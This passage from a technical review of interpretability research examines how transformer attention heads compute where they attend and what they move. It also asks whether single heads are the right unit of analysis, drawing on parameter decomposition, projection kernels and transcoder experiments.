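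In other cases, a pair of features can suggest a broader rule than the head follows. Another head joins the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The attributions paired a feature for "1" with features for three-digit endings, which suggests that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Explanations of individual scores did not reveal this limit.

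Contrastive covariance doesn't use SAE features, but its results depend on which comparison the researcher chooses. In the toy task, heads with enough room for Gaussian codes split each code into its coordinates. The method still returned the whole code, because the researchers had defined matching pairs by the whole code. In a language model, the method can confirm that a head uses an object's place in a list, but it can't find a feature that the researchers didn't think to compare.

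In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues propose learning the features from the head itself. Their method, QK diagonalization, gives the queries and keys separate encoders and lets each query feature interact only with the key feature with the same index. This would replace the square table of pairs with a single list. They presented the method as work in progress.

### Scores and their rivals

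Fully explaining one score doesn't explain the attention weight, because the weight also depends on the scores of all the other sources. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the negative terms at every position, but they have to look for the important ones by hand. Liu and Deng found that the average score between features was negative in nearly every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. This doesn't necessarily mean that the features inhibit attention, because the softmax produces the same weights when every source's score shifts by the same amount.

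We can solve part of this problem by subtracting each source feature's average activation over the other sources before multiplying, as Franco and Crovella did for singular pieces. In the example with "Sally" and "Florence", this removes the shared terms and leaves a contribution of 2 from the place feature. It still doesn't give each pair's share of the attention weight, because the softmax is not linear.

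### Which half is harder to read

Oskin's claim that the QK circuit is the readable half of a head is compatible with Jermyn and colleagues' view that the main unsolved problem is why models attend where they do. Oskin is talking about the attention pattern on a given text, while Jermyn and colleagues want to know what produces it.

The token lists that Oskin got from heads' outputs may be meaningless as much because of the use of vocabulary as because of the OV circuit itself. Oskin's own 125-million-parameter models limit each value to between 0 and 1, and their training included a pressure towards selectivity. In these models, 44–62% of value coordinates became selective detectors. An earlier attempt to tie the heads' outputs to the vocabulary failed because the values became constants that did not vary with the text. What a head carries can therefore be readable when its output isn't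 expressed in tokens, though this doesn't show that the values in ordinary models are readable.

Once the features are known, the OV circuit is simpler than the QK circuit. It acts on each source feature separately, while attention depends on every pair of features and on the competition between sources. In the multiple-choice head, Luger and colleagues found that the OV circuit copied whatever was stored at the source, and that all the variation between examples came from what the head matched.

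The OV circuit can also be hard to explain. Kamath and colleagues still don't know exactly what the agreement-checking heads read from "banana" to produce a feature for plausible statements. Jermyn and colleagues also found signs that where a head attends and what it moves are linked. When they learned features without regard to attention and then used them to model what heads move, the results were harder to interpret than when they learned both together. For an ordinary model, explaining why a head attends to a token is usually the harder task, but doing it separately may give the wrong features for describing what the head moves.

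## Whether a single head is the right unit

The query-key and output-value products describe one head at a time. The division into heads comes from the architecture, and the functions a model learns in training need not follow it. A head could do several unrelated jobs or share one job with other heads.

### Heads with several jobs

Earlier work on how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines identified a head that helps measure the width of the current line by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues examined the same head with HeadVis, a tool that shows where a head attends across a broad sample of text. They found that it is also the head that joins the two tokens of a year, and that it joins the pieces of long words, such as when it attends from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These three behaviours covered most of the examples they saw.

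Tokens that look different to a reader can produce similar queries and keys, so the head's three behaviours could still be one job. To check, Luger and colleagues took the token pairs with the largest outputs and projected the head's queries, keys and outputs onto the few directions along which each set varied most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in every projection. They treat this as a way to generate hypotheses. A stricter test, which they have not done, would be to find weights for three heads that each do one job and together reproduce the original head.

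On broad data, none of the multiple-choice head's strongest examples were multiple-choice questions, but the same projections gave one continuous cloud. Luger and colleagues guess that the head follows a single rule, finding content marked as relevant, but they have no description precise enough to test on every example.

The head that attends to misplaced cities is an intermediate case, because that pattern explains only part of its behaviour. After subtracting averages, a country's query had a mean cosine similarity of $-0.47$ with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with the keys of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a similarity of 0.17, so the head's weights reverse the sign.

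A head with several jobs can still be self-contained. Its outputs span up to $d_{head}$ dimensions, so it can write each job's result in a different direction, and later layers can read the results separately. A neuron writes in only one direction, so later layers need the outputs of other neurons to determine which of its meanings applies.

### A job that neither head does alone

*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* gives a simple example of two heads sharing a task. Together, they have to attend to both signal tokens in a text, which come from the numbers 1 to 4. In one solution, the first head attends only to 2 if it is present, and otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The second head follows the reverse order.

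| Signal tokens | First head attends to | Second head attends to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 and 1 | 4 | 1 |

Together, the heads always cover both tokens. Anyone who studied only the first head would find a preference for 2 over 3 and 3 over 4, with no apparent purpose.

### Rank-one parts that span heads

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* looks for shared jobs by breaking up the weights of a whole layer together. The model has 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six heads of 128 dimensions. Stacking the six query matrices of a layer gives one 768 by 768 matrix, and the same goes for the keys. The method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each matrix as a sum of rank-one parts:

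$$
W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^T.
$$

Each part reads the direction $v_c$ and writes the direction $u_c$. Unlike singular vectors, these directions don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than dimensions.

Many such sums give the same matrix, so training has to select one. A second network predicts how much each part matters on each token, from 0 to 1. Training pushes these values down, but the model's predictions must stay nearly the same when the unimportant parts are partly or fully removed, in any combination. An adversary searches for the most harmful combination. Removing all the unimportant parts at once would be too weak a test, because two parts that each matter could cancel each other, and removing both would have no effect. The final decomposition uses about 10,000 parts across 24 matrices, and an average of 205 parts matter on each token.

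To recover the individual heads, cut each $u_c$ into six blocks $u_c^h$, one per head. If $\tilde u_{c'} \tilde v_{c'}^T$ are the key parts, the QK matrix of head $h$ at offset $t$ is

$$
W_{QK}^h(t) = \sum_{c,c'} v_c \,\big( (u_c^h)^T R_{-t}\, \tilde u_{c'}^h \big)\, \tilde v_{c'}^T.
$$

The bracket is a single number, the strength of the pair in that head at that distance. The directions $v_c$ and $\tilde v_{c'}$ are the same for every head, but the strength can differ. For example, suppose two heads have one dimension each and no rotation. If the query part gives 2 in the first head and 1 in the second, and the key part gives 3 and $-1$, the pair has a strength of 6 in the first head and $-1$ in the second. The same match increases attention in the first head and slightly reduces it in the second.

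### Attention to recent tokens

In layer 1, counting from zero, 15 query parts and 48 key parts are in use, which makes only 720 pairs. Head 1 is a typical previous-token head, with around 60% of its attention on the previous token, but several other heads also attend to that token.

One pair seems to drive attention to recent tokens in all of these heads. Its query part matters on 96.7% of tokens and its key part on 99.8%. In several heads, the pair is strongest at short distances and becomes weak or negative further back. When the researchers removed the pair's query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query part made almost no difference.

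That experiment also removed the query part's interactions with the other 47 key parts. Most of the other query parts matter on far fewer tokens, so removing them was bound to have smaller average effects. The researchers got better evidence for the pair by subtracting only its contribution from the scores on individual prompts, which made attention to recent tokens collapse across the same heads.

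What the heads share may be quite simple. Barbero and colleagues' previous-token construction needs only a constant key and a constant query, which the rotation turns into attention to the previous token. Parts that matter on nearly every token could supply those constants to all the heads. The training objective also favours sharing, because it penalises one part used by six heads less than six separate parts. The finding may therefore show only that several heads use the same input, not that they cooperate.

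A second pair depends more on the text. It has the same query part, but its key part matters on only 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words such as "the". This pair raises attention to syntax boundaries, mostly at longer distances. Head 4 can attend to them many tokens back, while heads 0 and 5 attend to nearer ones. Head 1, the model's clearest previous-token head, also responds to this pair, so it has a second function that it shares with other heads.

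### Whether the heads carry the same information

Heads that attend to the same token could be redundant, or each could carry a different part of that token's vector. Five of the six heads in layer 1 seem to take part in attention to recent tokens. With 128 dimensions each, they could together read up to 640 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions.

To compare what two heads read, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* takes the cosine similarity between their matrices $W_{OV}^T W_{OV}$, treating each matrix as one long vector. For what they write, it uses $W_{OV} W_{OV}^T$. Random heads of this size have an expected similarity of about

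$$
\frac{d_{head}}{d_{model} + d_{head} + 1} = \frac{128}{897} \approx 0.143.
$$

The earlier comparison of these heads weighted directions by their use on real data. The heads' similarity was close to a simulated baseline, slightly below it for reading and slightly above it for writing. This is only weak evidence that the heads carry different information, because they would also be near the baseline if training did nothing to coordinate them.

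Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, use a measure that ignores singular values. If the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span two subspaces, the projection kernel is

$$
\|U^T U'\|_F^2,
$$

which is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between the subspaces. It runs from 0 to $d_{head}$. In GPT-2 small, two random head subspaces score about $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$, with a standard deviation of only about 0.11.

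Elhage and colleagues' composition score divides the Frobenius norm of the product of two heads' matrices by the product of their individual Frobenius norms, so large singular values dominate the score. Suppose $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ are perpendicular, and an earlier head writes to $e_1$ with singular value 10 and to $e_2$ with singular value 1.

| Later head reads | Projection kernel (maximum 2) | Composition score |
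|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ with 10, $e_3$ with 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| $e_2$ with 10, $e_1$ with 1 | 2 | 0.14 |

The composition score is better for finding strong channels, and the projection kernel is better for finding heads that use the same part of the residual stream.

Yamagiwa and colleagues tested whether heads in GPT-2 small with the same role in the John and Mary task overlap more than other pairs. On average, a same-role pair scored higher than another pair 81% of the time with the projection kernel and 79% with the composition score. This is compatible with the near-random overlap in the smaller model, because the 81% averages over query, key, value and output subspaces, and query subspaces departed furthest from the random baseline across all pairs of heads. Heads with the same role may look for similar things while moving different information.

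### Features carried by several heads

Jermyn and colleagues tested for shared jobs without decomposing any weights. Their multitoken transcoder learns features at the source token and moves each one with its own mixture of the layer's attention patterns:

$$
\hat y_i = \sum_f d_f \sum_h \ell_{fh} \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\, a_{jf}.
$$

Here $a_{jf}$ is the activation of feature $f$ at source $j$, $A_{ij}^h$ is the attention weight in head $h$, and $d_f$ is the direction the feature writes. The coefficient $\ell_{fh}$ measures how much feature $f$ relies on head $h$. Training fits $\hat y_i$ to either the output of the attention layer or the residual stream after it.

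Researchers trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, then repeated the training with each feature restricted to one head. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. More of its features also attended between tokens that seemed unrelated.

The mixtures were bound to do somewhat better, since a single head is a special case of a mixture. Mixtures can also subtract one pattern from another, as some features did to combine the current token with a negative copy of the previous one. The size of the gap and the less coherent features are therefore better evidence that heads share jobs than the fact that the mixtures did better.

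Jermyn and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of two layers together. This joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. They take this as evidence that features span layers as well as heads. But both layers read the same residual stream, and separate autoencoders count a feature twice if both layers read it. We would therefore expect overlapping inputs to halve the number even if the two layers had different functions.

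### Tying weight parts to features

Parameter decomposition may be hard to apply to larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, propose a version in which each weight part is paired with one feature of the model's activations and is active on the same tokens. Training requires the parts to reproduce the output of their matrix, not only the model's final predictions.

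The test used to compare the methods shows a language model four texts where one part is active and one text where a different part is active. The model has to pick the odd one out, and random guessing would score 0.20.

| Matrix | Tied to features | Adversarial decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| MLP input, GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| MLP output, Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Attention output, Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 |

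Adversarial decomposition performed close to chance in both larger models. This comparison covers one matrix per model, whereas the original work decomposed a whole model and found its parts about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder features. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that the layer 1 findings hold in large models.

Cao and colleagues also decomposed all of GPT-2 small's attention and MLP matrices and examined heads already known from the John and Mary task. In head 5.5, an induction head, one query part responds to names and one key part responds to tokens that follow names. Removing this pair suppressed the head's induction pattern, so the parts refined the existing description of the head rather than replacing it. Because the analysis started from known heads, it doesn't show whether the same parts also act in neighbouring heads.

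### The case for analysing heads

One argument for analyzing whole heads is that each head has its own softmax, so all the pairs of parts in a head compete and no pair has its own attention pattern. This competition may be why some heads in the small model attend to syntax boundaries only when they are nearby. The division into heads is also exact, while the decomposition into parts is an approximation. An adversary using only supposedly unimportant parts changed the small model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83 with 20 search steps and 25.3 with 160.

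Some heads have one dominant role. For example, copy suppression accounts for most of head 10.7's effect. Yamagiwa and colleagues cite this head as having several functions, partly because it also scores highly as an induction head. But copy suppression probably also explains its behavior in repeated text, so that score doesn't necessarily indicate a second role. Even in the 67-million-parameter model, not every role is shared by many heads. A pair that links verbs such as "is" to an earlier "it" acts mainly in head 3, slightly in head 5 and hardly at all elsewhere.

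Rank-one parts can also be too small a unit. A head that copies whatever it attends to applies one rule, but a method that gives each feature a single output direction splits that rule across many features. Jermyn and colleagues found groups of induction features with almost identical mixtures of heads. When they grouped features by these mixtures, the group sizes formed a continuum, with no sign of a typical number of dimensions for a function. For copying, a whole head may be closer to the natural unit than any of its parts.

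The evidence for shared jobs also depends on what counts as sharing. A month after the parameter decomposition appeared, Luger and colleagues wrote that they knew of no confirmed example in a real language model of an attention feature spread over several heads. To meet their standard, a behaviour must be hard to interpret in any one head and become clear only when several are viewed together, as in the toy model with reversed preferences. Attention to recent tokens doesn't qualify, because it is visible in each head separately. The model's 24 heads may also share jobs more than the thousands in a large model do, but no one has yet compared them.
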